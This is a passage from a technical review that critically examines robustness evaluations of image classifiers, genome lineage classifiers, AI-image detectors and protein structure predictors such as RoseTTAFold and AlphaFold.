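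| CARD-Deck, built to withstand corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 78.1% | +5.4 |

The second network has higher effective robustness than the first, but its accuracy on the shifted images is 7.5 points lower. Effective robustness helps a researcher find out whether a training method adds anything beyond ordinary accuracy. Someone choosing a model should look at accuracy on the shifted images instead.

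The measure also requires a line that fits the models' results well. Li and colleagues found an $R^2$ above 0.9 for most shifts, meaning that the line explained more than 90% of the variation between models. For Gaussian and shot noise, $R^2$ was close to 0 among ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models and about 0.8 among adversarially trained ones. When $R^2$ is near 0, ordinary accuracy doesn't help predict accuracy on the shifted inputs, so a model's distance from the line means little.

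### Simulated damage and real cameras

Corrupting an image with a program is easy, but the results are useful only if they also apply to images from real cameras. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, checked this on 44 classifiers. They used existing collections of ImageNet pictures that people had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again under 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions.

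For each picture that a model had classified correctly, they made 18 corrupted versions and averaged the probability that the model gave to the true class. They treated pictures with a low average as risky. They then measured what share of the failures on real recaptures a tester would find by checking only the riskiest 20% of pictures. Checking a random 20% would find about 20% of the failures.

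| How the tester ranks the pictures | Failures found, mild screen conditions | Failures found, mild print conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 corrupted versions | 67% | 45% |
| Average over 18 versions with geometric or brightness-curve changes | 60% | 37% |
| The model's confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |

The simulated corruptions carry information about individual pictures beyond their class. Wei and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance). When they gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, the AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints. These figures are for mild conditions, defined as those in which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy. In the extreme print conditions, where the models averaged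 below 20%, the AUC was 0.512, so the simulated corruptions barely helped predict which pictures would fail.

The study also shows why testers should save a model's answer for each image. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 pictures, and a new camera makes it wrong on 100 that it used to get right and right on 80 that it used to get wrong. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, but at least 18% of the answers have changed, which anyone relying on particular answers would notice.

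*CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image generator to add shifts such as snow in gradual steps. Models were more accurate on the generated images than on real photographs of the same kinds of weather, so the benchmark's figures overestimate accuracy on those photographs. The paper attributes the gap to the real photographs also differing in size, quality and noise. This seems likely, but the generated weather may also be too mild.

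In practice, several distribution shifts often occur at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained and tested more than 100,000 models and found that a combination of shifts usually reduced performance more than a single shift. They also found that a model that improved on one shift tended to improve on others, so testing a few shifts may indicate whether a model has improved more broadly. Testing every combination is impractical, since ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions alone form 105 pairs, or 2,625 if each corruption can have any of five severities.

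Testing on more images gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under one shift, but it doesn't help with a shift that nobody has collected. Benchmarks contain the shifts that researchers thought of and could obtain. These aren't a random sample of future conditions, so the average accuracy across them has no margin of error that covers the next shift. Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without the correct labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of these methods using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods worked on some kinds of shift, such as synthetic corruptions, but not across the full range of complex real ones. They avoid the need for labels, but they still need images from the new shift, so they can't estimate accuracy before it occurs.

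### Does robustness to attacks carry over?

Li and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy on ordinary images, which AutoAttack measures, predicts plain accuracy on shifted images, such as those with fog or from a new camera. They compared the two measures across 706 models, most of them adversarially trained, and found "no evident correlation" on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet.

They also attacked the shifted images. Their better-known result is that robust accuracy on these images followed robust accuracy on ordinary images almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 or 0.99 on CIFAR-10. So a network that resists attacks better than other networks on clear images usually does so on foggy ones too. This matters for a system that faces an attacker in bad weather, but it doesn't show how often the weather alone causes an error.

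Robust accuracy also fell under shift, by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 network lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Li and colleagues extended their lines to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The line for newly collected images gives 0.64 × 100 − 6.3, or about 58%, and the line for corruptions gives about 75%, for an average of 66%. The best network in the study had about 71% robust accuracy on ordinary images, so this extrapolation assumes that the lines stay straight well beyond the data.

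Whether attack robustness seems to predict accuracy under shift depends on which models a study includes. Li and colleagues report individual results for 20 CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks. Among these, the correlation between robust accuracy on ordinary images and plain accuracy on shifted images is 0.88. The paper also lists two networks trained to withstand corruptions, which classify 84% and 80% of the shifted images correctly, more than any of the 20, but have robust accuracy of 1% or less. Including these two changes the correlation to −0.35.

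The high correlation among the 20 probably arises because larger networks and extra training data improve accuracy on ordinary, shifted and attacked images together. Comparing networks of the same architecture removes part of this effect. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) did so with 55 ImageNet models and found that, within an architecture, there was a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts. Pre-training on more data improved robustness to natural shifts. On the OODRobustBench website, Li and colleagues argue that the linear trend in the original RobustBench paper was not a reliable basis for prediction because it came from 39 models of two architectures and three CIFAR-10 shifts.

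There is also evidence that adversarial training helps directly, at least with changes that resemble pixel noise. In PRBench, the adversarially trained network was right far more often than the ordinary one under strong uniform noise. Li and colleagues also credit adversarial training with raising accuracy on corrupted images. The attack used in training changes images in a way that is similar to pixel noise but unlike a new background or camera angle.

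The trade-off may arise because classifiers use features that an attacker can easily erase. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that these features may still survive other changes, such as blur or compression. If they do, a network that has learned to ignore them loses useful information.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examine another reason, which is that training can favour the wrong feature. In a standard dataset of waterbirds and land birds, the background usually matches the bird, so a classifier can learn to recognise water instead of the bird. Their model has one feature that always agrees with the label and another that agrees only most of the time. They fitted a linear classifier, shifted the training data against it, and fitted a second classifier to the shifted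 data. With large L-infinity shifts, the second classifier relied more on whichever was easier to recognise, the bird or the background. With a moderate bias in the data, such shifts often reduced the reliance on the background. This could explain why studies disagree, but the evidence comes from linear classifiers and artificial data.

For now, a classifier that ranks high on an adversarial attack leaderboard still needs to be tested on shifted images. Its rank is weak evidence that it will classify foggy images accurately, and almost no evidence that it will do so for images from a new hospital.

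### Sequencing errors in virus genomes

In genetic data, natural changes include sequencing errors. Ali, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking machine learning robustness in Covid-19 genome sequence classification*, tested programs that assign a coronavirus genome to one of 41 lineages, or family branches. Sequencing machines read a genome in many overlapping fragments. Illumina machines produce short fragments with error rates under 1%, and PacBio machines produce long ones with error rates of up to 15%.

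The study began with 8,220 nearly error-free genomes. For each one, a simulator generated fragments with the errors typical of a sequencing machine. Other software aligned the fragments with the original genome, identified apparent mutations and assembled a new sequence, which could now contain false mutations. Most of the classifiers took only counts of the 64 possible three-letter strings as input. One was a small neural network, a multi-layer perceptron. Ali and colleagues left larger neural networks out of the error tests because they had done poorly on the original genomes. The table gives the share of correct answers, with two existing lineage-naming tools in the last rows.

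| Classifier | Original genomes | Illumina, 5,000 fragments | Illumina, 20,000 fragments | PacBio, depth 5 | PacBio, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 87% | 68% | 68% | 1% | 1% |
| Random forest | 82% | 72% | 71% | 29% | 28% |
| Neural network | 75% | 68% | 63% | 28% | 2% |
| Covidex | 94% | 94% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Nextclade | 94% | 76% | 77% | 0% | 0% |

A program that always named the most common lineage, which accounts for 2,271 of the 8,220 genomes, would be right 27.6% of the time, so the scores of 28% and 29% don't indicate partial robustness. Ali and colleagues conclude that a different encoding of the genomes, based on letter frequencies by position, withstands PacBio errors better. But classifiers using that encoding had reached at most 34% on the original genomes, so they had little accuracy to lose. At depths 5 and 10, six of the seven scored 27%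 to 30%, again close to the rate for always naming the most common lineage. At depths 15 and 20, five of the seven scored 1% or less.

The existing tools scored zero on these genomes because both assigned them to "B", a broad branch that contains the correct lineages. The scoring counts this as an error, but a vague answer would do a laboratory less harm than a confident wrong one.

For Illumina errors, the table probably understates the loss of accuracy. The original genomes used for testing were held back during training, but each altered genome is a copy of one that the classifier had trained on. A new patient's genome would be unfamiliar to the classifier and also contain sequencing errors. The number of fragments is also not a simple measure of the amount of error. Reading a genome more times should help to cancel errors, yet Covidex fell from 78% to 0% when the PacBio depth doubled.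 Another classifier, naive Bayes, scored 3% on the original genomes and 69% on the Illumina copies, which suggests that the two experiments differed in more than the sequencing errors. The collapse under simulated PacBio errors is too large to be explained by these problems, but the smaller differences between methods are not reliable.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

Sharing an image online usually changes it, because platforms resize and compress uploads and users pass on screenshots. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images against such changes. Its main detector added a small classifier to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On unprocessed images, the detector had an AUC of 0.996 and mistook 5.5% of the fakes for real photographs.

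They then attacked the detector with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack could change only the bottom 22% of the picture, and each pixel value there by at most 16/255. At every step it simulated resizing, compression and screenshots so that its changes would survive them. With a separate change for each image, the AUC fell to 0.705 and the detector missed 78% of the fakes. A single pattern for all images reduced the AUC to 0.923, and the detector missed 34.5% of the fakes.

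Budhkar and colleagues conclude that laboratory tests substantially overestimate robustness in deployment. The results support this for a forger who uses a copy of the detector to prepare images. They don't show how well the detector handles ordinary fakes posted without an attack, because the study doesn't report accuracy on processed images that weren't attacked. The drop in accuracy could therefore come almost entirely from the attack.

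The study reports 88.5% accuracy under the attack that hid 78% of the fakes, but on the test set it describes, with equal numbers of real and fake images, accuracy could not exceed 61%. The detector's near-perfect score before the attack may also be partly due to the choice of images. The real photographs came from STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels wide, and the study enlarged them to 224. The image generator normally produces larger images, so the detector may have learned to recognise enlargement. Running the unattacked images through the same simulated processing, with real photographs of the same original size as the fakes, would separate these effects.

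## Searching for the worst mutation: attack tests on protein structure predictors

In 2021 Jha and colleagues adapted the attack test from images to proteins. They searched for a few replacements in a protein's sequence that would change RoseTTAFold's predicted structure as much as possible. In 2023 Alkhouri and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, ran a similar test on AlphaFold 2. Both programs now have newer versions, and *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* (2026) reports the opposite for AlphaFold 3, whose predictions stayed the same after testers replaced up to 40% of the residues. The older studies are still useful because they show how hard it is to separate the effect of a mutation from other reasons for a changed prediction.

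### The attack on RoseTTAFold

If $A(S)$ is the structure that the network predicts for sequence $S$, the attack looks for

$$\max_{S'} D_{\text{str}}\left(A(S), A(S')\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(S,S') \le 20,$$

where $D$ is the BLOSUM distance and $D_{\text{str}}$ is some measure of the difference between two structures. The limit of 20 leaves room for ten changes of leucine to isoleucine but only one of tryptophan to alanine. Once the search has ended, Jha and colleagues superimpose the original and mutant structures and calculate the RMSD. Their robustness measure is its inverse, so a change of 2 Å gives a robustness of 0.5 and a change of 20 Å gives 0.05.

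$D_{\text{str}}$ should not depend on a structure's position or orientation, because a predictor can place the same structure anywhere in space, facing any way. Summing the squared distances between each residue's coordinates in the original and mutant structures fails this requirement. If a mutant's structure is identical to the original but lies 10 Å to one side, each residue adds 100 to the sum, and a protein of 100 residues scores 10,000. The search would then rank this mutant above one whose fold has changed slightly.

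Jha and colleagues therefore compare the distances within each structure:

$$D_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{i,j}\left(d_{ij} - d'_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the squared distance between residues $i$ and $j$ in the original prediction and $d'_{ij}$ is the same quantity in the mutant's. Shifting or turning a structure leaves all these distances as they were, so the search gains nothing by it. Superimposing the structures at every step would also have solved the problem, and more cheaply, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the protein's length. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

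Pairwise distances also cannot distinguish a structure from its mirror image. Jha and colleagues treat the two as essentially the same. But natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, so a mirror-image fold would be a serious error, and this search does not favor mutations that produce one.

To save time, the main experiments track one long distance instead of the distances between all pairs of residues. The program starts from any residue, finds the residue $l$ farthest from it, and then finds the residue $m$ farthest from $l$. The distance from $l$ to $m$ is at least half the greatest distance in the structure. If $a$ and $b$ are the two residues farthest apart, the distance between them is at most the distance from $a$ to $l$ plus the distance from $l$ to $b$, and neither of these is longer than the distance from $l$ to $m$. This method reduced the search time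 per protein from between one and 25 hours to between 11 minutes and about two hours.

This guarantee covers the length of a structure, not RMSD. A protein's middle can rearrange while its ends stay the same distance apart, and a loose tail can change the longest distance while the rest of the protein stays still. Jha and colleagues state that the fast search found at least 0.69 times the RMSD found by the exact search, but in their results the ratio ranges from 0.56 to 0.93 and is below 0.69 for four of the ten proteins.

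| Protein | Fast search (Å) | Exact search (Å) | Coordinate search (Å) | Error of the original prediction (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPS synthetase 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Purine synthesis protein | 0.73 | 1.10 | 0.04 | 1.30 |
| Interferon stimulator | 5.03 | 9.05 | 3.69 | 4.11 |
| Magnesium transporter CorA | 6.76 | 8.87 | 0.29 | 7.59 |
| Yeast termination factor eRF3 | 6.87 | 11.53 | 0.17 | unknown |
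| Copper-transporting ATPase 2 | 8.50 | 10.60 | 5.01 | 12.36 |
| Sodium channel type 9 | 15.36 | 25.64 | 14.93 | 25.45 |
| TRPM8 channel | 19.00 | 21.81 | 17.56 | 10.93 |
| Yeast transcription factor SFP1 | 25.64 | 28.45 | 21.53 | unknown |
| Patched homolog 1 | 34.16 | 36.65 | 18.13 | 37.28 |

The headline range of 0.119 to 34.162 Å comes from the fast search. The coordinate search found a smaller change for every protein. For eRF3, the fast search's change was 42 times as large, though the paper gives 37 as the greatest ratio.

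Raising the BLOSUM limit from 20 to 40 increased the change found in all ten proteins. Jha and colleagues take this as a sign that less similar sequences produce less similar predictions. That trend is plausible, but the measured sizes of the changes are unreliable, because for six of the ten proteins the exact search found a larger change at 20 than the fast search found at 40. Every sequence within 20 units is also within 40, so the fast search missed an allowed mutant that changed the prediction more. As with images, a poor search makes a network look more robust than it is, and a difference between two proteins may partly reflect how well the search worked on each.

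### The claimed link with accuracy

Jha and colleagues wanted their measure to warn users about predictions they should not trust. They compared it with the true error, which is the RMSD between RoseTTAFold's prediction for the unmutated protein and the structure measured in the laboratory. They report a correlation with a magnitude of 0.917 and conclude that predictions with low robustness "cannot be trusted".

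Only eight of the ten proteins had a known structure, so the standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.917 runs from about 0.60 to 0.985. Patched homolog 1 lies far from the other proteins on both scales. Without it, the correlation is about 0.77, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.97.

The 0.917 correlation is also for the RMSD found by the attack, whereas the paper defines robustness as the inverse of that RMSD. The inverse correlates with the true error at only about −0.44. Inverting exaggerates the differences between proteins that hardly changed and shrinks those between proteins that changed a lot. PAPS synthetase 1 has an inverse of 8.4, the purine synthesis protein 1.4 and every other protein 0.2 or less, so a single protein dominates the calculation.

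Ranks avoid both problems because they ignore how far apart the values are. The rank correlation between the attack's RMSD and the true error is about 0.93, so the proteins that changed most tended to be the ones predicted worst. The exact search does slightly better, with an ordinary correlation of 0.95 that falls only to 0.89 without Patched. The association therefore looks real for these eight proteins, but they can't show how well it would hold for others. Five of the six with large errors sit in cell membranes, while the two predicted well are soluble enzymes, so the type of protein may explain much of the pattern.

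Jha and colleagues also compared the attack's warning with that of an existing tool, DeepAccNet, a network that estimates the accuracy of a given structure without any attack. They reported a correlation of 0.869 for DeepAccNet, against 0.917 for the attack. With eight proteins, that difference is meaningless, and the rank correlation is 0.93 for both.

The eight known structures give another reason to doubt the claim that RoseTTAFold is fragile. In image tests, an attack counts as a success only if the network classified the original image correctly. Six of the eight predictions were between 4.1 and 37.3 Å from the laboratory structure before anyone replaced a residue. The other two were within 1.3 Å, and the exact search moved them by 0.15 and 1.1 Å. RoseTTAFold therefore withstood the attack in the study's only two clear cases of an accurate original prediction.

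### AlphaFold 2 and the worst of twenty mutants

Alkhouri and colleagues tested far more proteins with a much simpler search. For each of 111 proteins, they drew 20 random sequences with at most five replacements and a BLOSUM distance of at most 20. They ran AlphaFold 2 on each and kept the mutant with the largest RMSD from the original prediction. The proteins had between 22 and 2,511 residues. The group later counted only 29 COVID-19 sequences among them, although the 2023 paper describes all 111 as COVID-19 proteins.

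Across the 111 proteins, the worst mutants had an average RMSD of 14.78 Å and an average GDT-TS of about 35% (34.95% in the paper's results, 37.95% in its text). The results varied widely between proteins. The RMSD was at most 0.96 Å for cyclophilin A, a compact enzyme that kept a GDT-TS of 99.5%, but reached 50.8 Å for MAVS, a signalling protein in the antiviral response.

AlphaFold's confidence barely changed. The average pLDDT of SGTA, a human protein of 313 residues, was 80.2 before mutation and 80.6 after, although the predicted structure changed by 14.4 Å. Even at the five replaced residues, pLDDT fell only from 94.8 to 93.7. Mutating high-confidence rather than low-confidence residues made no consistent difference to the RMSD.

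Alkhouri and colleagues compared these figures with AlphaFold's median GDT-TS of 92.4% in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which groups predict structures that are not yet public. They concluded that AlphaFold "is generally not robust". The comparison is unfair to AlphaFold for two reasons. CASP compares predictions with laboratory structures, whereas Alkhouri and colleagues compared them with other predictions. CASP also scores most large proteins one domain at a time (a domain is a compact part that folds largely on its own), but Alkhouri and colleagues superimposed the whole chain once.

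In 2024, Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues published the journal version, *Exploring The Predictive Capabilities of AlphaFold Using Adversarial Protein Sequences*. They reported the same averages but no longer claimed that AlphaFold is susceptible to such sequences. Instead, they wrote that it can generally handle them because the folded regions survive. They had added one new measure of structural similarity, but the predictions were the same, and the change in conclusion came almost entirely from reinterpreting the old results.

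### What the NP-completeness proof covers

Both versions prove that attacking a structure predictor is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a network, a sequence, a scoring table and two limits $L$ and $U$, whether any mutant within a BLOSUM distance of $L$ has a predicted structure at least $U$ away from the original. Checking a proposed mutant is easy because it takes one prediction, but finding one may be hard, which the proof shows by encoding a known hard problem in a network.

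The known problem is CLIQUE, which asks whether a group of $k$ points in a diagram are all joined to one another by lines. In the proof, each point becomes a residue, and every residue starts as asparagine. Changing one to lysine costs 6 BLOSUM units, so a limit of $6k$ allows $k$ changes. The authors then wire up a network that counts the lines joining changed residues and moves the first residue of the structure by that number along each of the three axes. With $k$ changed residues, the count can be at most

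$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2},$$

and it reaches this value only if all $k$ points are joined. Setting $U$ to the matching RMSD means that an attack succeeds exactly when the diagram contains such a group. For $k = 3$, the attacker has 18 units to spend and must find a triangle.

The printed proof omits two details, neither of which affects the result. The wiring it describes would count the ends of lines, and counting whole lines requires one extra neuron per line that switches on only when both ends have changed. The proof also leaves out the superposition step, which would multiply the RMSD by a constant that could be absorbed into $U$.

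The result implies little about AlphaFold. Unless P = NP, which hardly any computer scientist expects, it rules out an efficient method that works for every possible network, including networks built to contain a puzzle. AlphaFold is one particular network, and nobody has shown that its weak points are hard to find. The proof also requires the number of replacements to grow with $k$. With a fixed maximum of five, as in the experiments, the number of mutants grows only as the fifth power of the protein's length, so trying them all is efficient in the theoretical sense. In practice it would still take far too long, because twenty predictions took Alkhouri and colleagues 0.86 days on average, or about an hour each.

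### Did the mutations cause the change?

Picking the worst of 20 mutants makes any spread in the predictions look larger. For five proteins, Alkhouri and colleagues also report the average and standard deviation across all 20.

| Protein | Average RMSD (Å) | Standard deviation (Å) | Worst RMSD (Å) | Standard deviations between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTA | 9.2 | 3.8 | 14.4 | 1.4 |
| Syntaxin-17 | 15.9 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
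| HLA-A | 3.8 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| MyD88 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| SARS ORF3a | 8.5 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 1.9 |

The largest of 20 values drawn from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The worst mutants are therefore about as extreme as chance would make them, and nothing suggests that the search found especially harmful replacements. Even the average mutant's predicted structure had moved a long way, with an RMSD of about 8.4 Å and a GDT-TS of about 56% over the whole set.

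This could mean that AlphaFold 2 reacts strongly to almost any five replacements, or that its predictions for these proteins vary a lot even when the sequence doesn't change. AlphaFold 2 picks some of the sequences it reads from the MSA at random, and the standard program runs five separately trained networks and ranks their predictions by confidence. The top prediction for a mutant may therefore come from a different network than the top prediction for the original. A tester could measure this variation by predicting the unchanged sequence 20 times and calculating the same RMSD. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Alkhouri and colleagues report doing so, so readers can't correct the results for it.

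The supplementary results of Alkhouri and colleagues hint that the problem is serious. They ran the whole test twice with the same limits on mutations, once with AlphaFold's full sequence databases and once with a reduced set. For nsp4, a coronavirus protein of 494 residues, the mutants' predicted structures moved by an average of 2.9 Å with the reduced databases and 14.4 Å with the full ones. The worst mutant with the full databases moved by 17.0 Å, so most of the 20 must have moved nearly as far. One likely explanation is that the mutants' predicted structures resembled one another and the original prediction was the outlier. The two runs may also have changed different parts of the chain.

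In another of their experiments, however, the mutations probably did have some effect. They attacked six proteins with mutants at BLOSUM distances of exactly 20, 30 and 40. The RMSD was larger at 40 than at 20 for all six, and the average rose from 17.0 to 19.1 and then 21.8 Å, a trend that repeat variation alone would not produce. But the effect looks modest compared with the total RMSD. A straight line fitted to the three averages gives about 12 Å at a distance of zero, where nothing has changed. This is a crude extrapolation from six proteins, but it is consistent with a large contribution from repeat variation.

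### Loose ends and moving domains

RMSD also counts the movement of stretches that have no fixed shape, which AlphaFold usually marks with a pLDDT below 50. Alkhouri and colleagues list the share of such residues in each protein, so readers can check how far they account for the results.

In 33 of the proteins, fewer than 5% of residues had a pLDDT below 50, and the median RMSD of the worst mutant was 3.8 Å. In the 25 proteins where at least 25% of residues had a pLDDT below 50, the median was 27 Å. MAVS, whose predicted structure changed the most, has 61% of its residues below 50, and cyclophilin A has none. The proteins in the second group are also longer, which tends to raise RMSD. Either way, the average of 14.78 Å depends as much on which proteins were chosen as on how AlphaFold behaves.

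Regions without a fixed shape do not fully explain the low GDT-TS scores. Alkhouri and colleagues also calculated GDT-TS separately for residues at different confidence levels, and it was often low even where AlphaFold was most confident. In syntaxin-17, 40% of residues had a pLDDT above 90, but their GDT-TS was only 29%.

A hinge between two domains could produce this result. Suppose a protein has two rigid domains of equal size and the link between them bends. Each domain keeps its exact shape, but no single superposition can fit both, so residues in at least one domain end up far from their counterparts. RMSD and GDT-TS then show a large change. The pLDDT correctly stays high because most residues have the same surroundings as before, so constant confidence is not a sign of overconfidence in such cases. The pairwise distances that Jha and colleagues used don't remove this problem, since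 a bend changes the distances between the two domains.

The journal version relies on this explanation. Alkhouri and colleagues point to images in which the folded regions look alike, and they add GraSR, a trained network that turns a structure into a list of 400 numbers and allows for rotated domains. In the five proteins they describe, the distance between the lists for the original and the mutant ranged from 0.07 to 0.16. They take this as a sign that AlphaFold preserved the folds. But they don't report the distance between two unrelated proteins, or between two predictions of the same protein, so a reader can't tell whether 0.16 is small. Superimposing each domain separately, or using lDDT, would have tested the explanation directly.

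### A directed search scored against laboratory structures

In *AF2-Mutation*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2023) did use lDDT to compare each mutant's prediction with the laboratory structure of the original protein. They attacked AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins with only three edits per protein. One version of the attack could only replace residues, with any other amino acid and no BLOSUM limit. A mixed version could also insert and delete residues. They switched off random masking and dropout in the network, which removes some of the variation between repeated predictions that the earlier studies left in.

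Their search method, differential evolution, needs no gradients. It describes each mutant by nine numbers, which give the type of edit, the position and the new amino acid for each of the three edits. The program starts with 32 random mutants. To make a new one, it takes three existing mutants $a$, $b$ and $c$, calculates

$$v = a + W(b - c)$$

with a fixed weight $W$, and mixes the result with a fourth mutant, the parent. If the new mutant's prediction is less accurate than the parent's, it takes the parent's place. The search ran for four rounds.

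Rebuilding the MSA for every candidate would have taken too long, so Yuan and colleagues rebuilt it only for the final mutant. During the search, they edited the existing MSA instead. For a replacement, they left the other sequences unchanged. For an insertion, they gave the other sequences a gap at that position, and for a deletion, they removed the column.

| Attack with three edits | Average change in lDDT, shortcut MSA | Average change in lDDT, rebuilt MSA |
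|---|---|---|
| Replacements only | −8.7 points | −4.4 points |
| Replacements, insertions and deletions | −33.3 points | −10.8 points |

With a proper MSA, the apparent damage fell by half for replacements and by two-thirds for mixed edits. A test that mutates the target but keeps an artificial MSA can therefore greatly exaggerate a predictor's fragility. The smaller figures may still understate the worst case, because the search chose mutants for the damage they did with the artificial MSA. A search that rebuilt the MSA for each mutant might have found worse ones.

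Yuan and colleagues also compared their attack with the worst of an equal number of random mutants, a baseline that the earlier AlphaFold study lacked. The directed search lowered lDDT by 7.0 points more than this baseline for replacements and 12.3 points more for mixed edits. These margins were probably measured on the shortcut MSAs, because on the rebuilt ones they would mean that even the worst random mutants improved the predictions on average, which is hard to believe. On the shortcut MSAs, the random mixed edits would have lowered lDDT by about 21 points, so much of the large drop from mixed edits would not have required a directed search.

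A loss of 4.4 points out of 100 is a far milder change than a GDT-TS of 35%, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different proteins, numbers of edits and reference structures. Still, one would expect this contrast if much of the movement that Alkhouri and colleagues measured came from tails and hinges, which lDDT largely ignores. Confidence was also more informative here, with a correlation between AlphaFold's pLDDT and the measured lDDT of 0.66 for replacements and 0.76 for mixed edits.

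Some accurate predictions did become much worse after the edits. AlphaFold's prediction for one CASP14 protein, T1068, had an lDDT of 91, and three edits lowered it by 35 points even with a rebuilt MSA. The RoseTTAFold study had no such case. But both scores use the unedited protein's structure as the reference, and nobody has measured the edited protein's structure. If the edits would disturb that structure, the prediction should have changed.

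The same doubt applies to SPNS2, a protein that carries molecules across cell membranes. AlphaFold first predicted a shape that opens towards the inside of the cell, but after the attack replaced three residues, it predicted one that opens towards the outside. Transporters of this family switch between the two shapes as they work, and an earlier study had linked one of the replaced residues to a bond that may hold the inward-facing shape in place. Yuan and colleagues present the result as a way to find residues that control a protein's shape, although they did not make the mutant to check. The same result would count as a failure under a robustness measure based on the largest change.

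## Mutations that ought to change the predicted structure

A structure predictor also fails if its output stays the same when the real protein changes shape. An abstract on Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of molecular structures, describes how researchers turned one small protein into another, mutation by mutation, and found that a single amino acid change could switch the fold. The first protein binds antibodies and consists of four strands and a helix, while the second binds albumin, a blood protein, and consists of three helices.

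Clean switches like this are rare, and a harmful mutation more often loosens a protein's structure or stops it from folding. An early letter about AlphaFold 2, *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, warned that the program seemed to miss the structural effects of replacing single amino acids.

### Replacing up to 70% of the residues

Feldman and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on 200 proteins whose structures became public after September 2021, the cutoff for its training data. Half were single chains and half were multi-chain complexes. Each half contained 50 "similar" proteins, which share at least 30% of their sequence with an older protein of known structure, and 50 "novel" ones, which do not.

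For each protein, they made versions with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70% of the residues replaced, each keeping the previous version's replacements and adding more. They chose replacements meant to do as much damage as possible, such as a large polar residue in place of a small water-repelling one. They also favoured the middle of the chain, where a residue's weight in the random selection was up to ten times that of a residue at either end. The middle of the chain is not necessarily the middle of the folded protein, but targeting buried residues directly gave almost the same results. In a second experiment, they deleted 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the residues.

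They compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the unmutated protein and counted the fold as preserved if the TM-score was at least 0.5. Single chains still kept their fold on average when 40% of their residues were replaced, and the great majority kept it when 10% were deleted. Complexes changed sooner, although more than 40% kept their overall fold when 40% of their residues were replaced. The contacts between chains were more fragile, and about half of the predicted interfaces no longer matched the original prediction when 20% of the residues were replaced. Novel and similar proteins behaved alike.

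In their discussion, Feldman and colleagues claim that the fold stays unchanged even at 70% replacement, but their results don't support this. One protein's TM-score fell from 0.57 at 40% replacement to 0.27 at 70%, and the average RMSD reached 28.8 Å at 70%. They also describe a collapse at that level when they compare AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold.

AlphaFold 3's overall confidence score fell slowly as more residues were replaced. Users commonly treat a score above 0.6 as high confidence. The average was 0.73 with 5% of the residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%, and it dropped into the low-confidence range only at 40%. A protein that doesn't fold has no single correct structure, and the closest AlphaFold 3 can come to indicating this is a low confidence score. If the mutants with 40% of their residues replaced do unfold, the low scores indicated this even though the predicted shapes did not.

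ESMFold, which uses no MSA, changed its predictions at lower levels of mutation than AlphaFold 3. Feldman and colleagues ran it on the 100 single chains with the same mutations. The two programs responded similarly to deletions, though ESMFold was slightly more sensitive. As the share of replaced residues rose from 20% to 40%, the similarity between ESMFold's new and original predictions dropped sharply, while AlphaFold 3's declined gradually. With 40% of one protein's residues replaced, the TM-score was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold.

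In the main experiment, Feldman and colleagues mutated the target sequence but left the rest of the MSA unchanged. The outdated MSA could have kept the predictions close to the original fold, so they repeated the test with a new database search for every mutant. The predictions changed slightly less than in the main experiment.

The study's main limit is that nobody has measured the mutants' real structures, so it can show that AlphaFold 3 responds weakly to mutation but not which of the unchanged predictions are wrong. Feldman and colleagues argue that real proteins would hardly ever tolerate so many deliberately harmful replacements. This is convincing when 20% or 40% of residues are replaced. At 5%, a protein of 200 residues has only ten replacements, and some proteins might keep their fold.

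### Fold-switching proteins

A fold-switching protein can take on two structures with the same or nearly the same sequence, often in response to a signal in the cell. These proteins are a better test because laboratories have measured both structures. The review *Fold-switching proteins* reports that AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold all fail to predict both structures consistently.

Feldman and colleagues mutated 15 fold-switching proteins and concentrated the replacements in regions that earlier experiments had linked to switching. AlphaFold 3's predictions stayed close to the originals until 40% of the residues had changed, with an average TM-score of 0.63. ESMFold's predictions diverged once more than 10% had changed.

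This is weaker evidence of a missed switch than it seems. The replacements appear to follow the same damaging scheme as in the main experiment, so a real mutant might unfold instead of switching. The TM-score also covers the whole chain, so if the switching region is a tenth of the chain, it can refold completely and still leave a TM-score of about 0.9.

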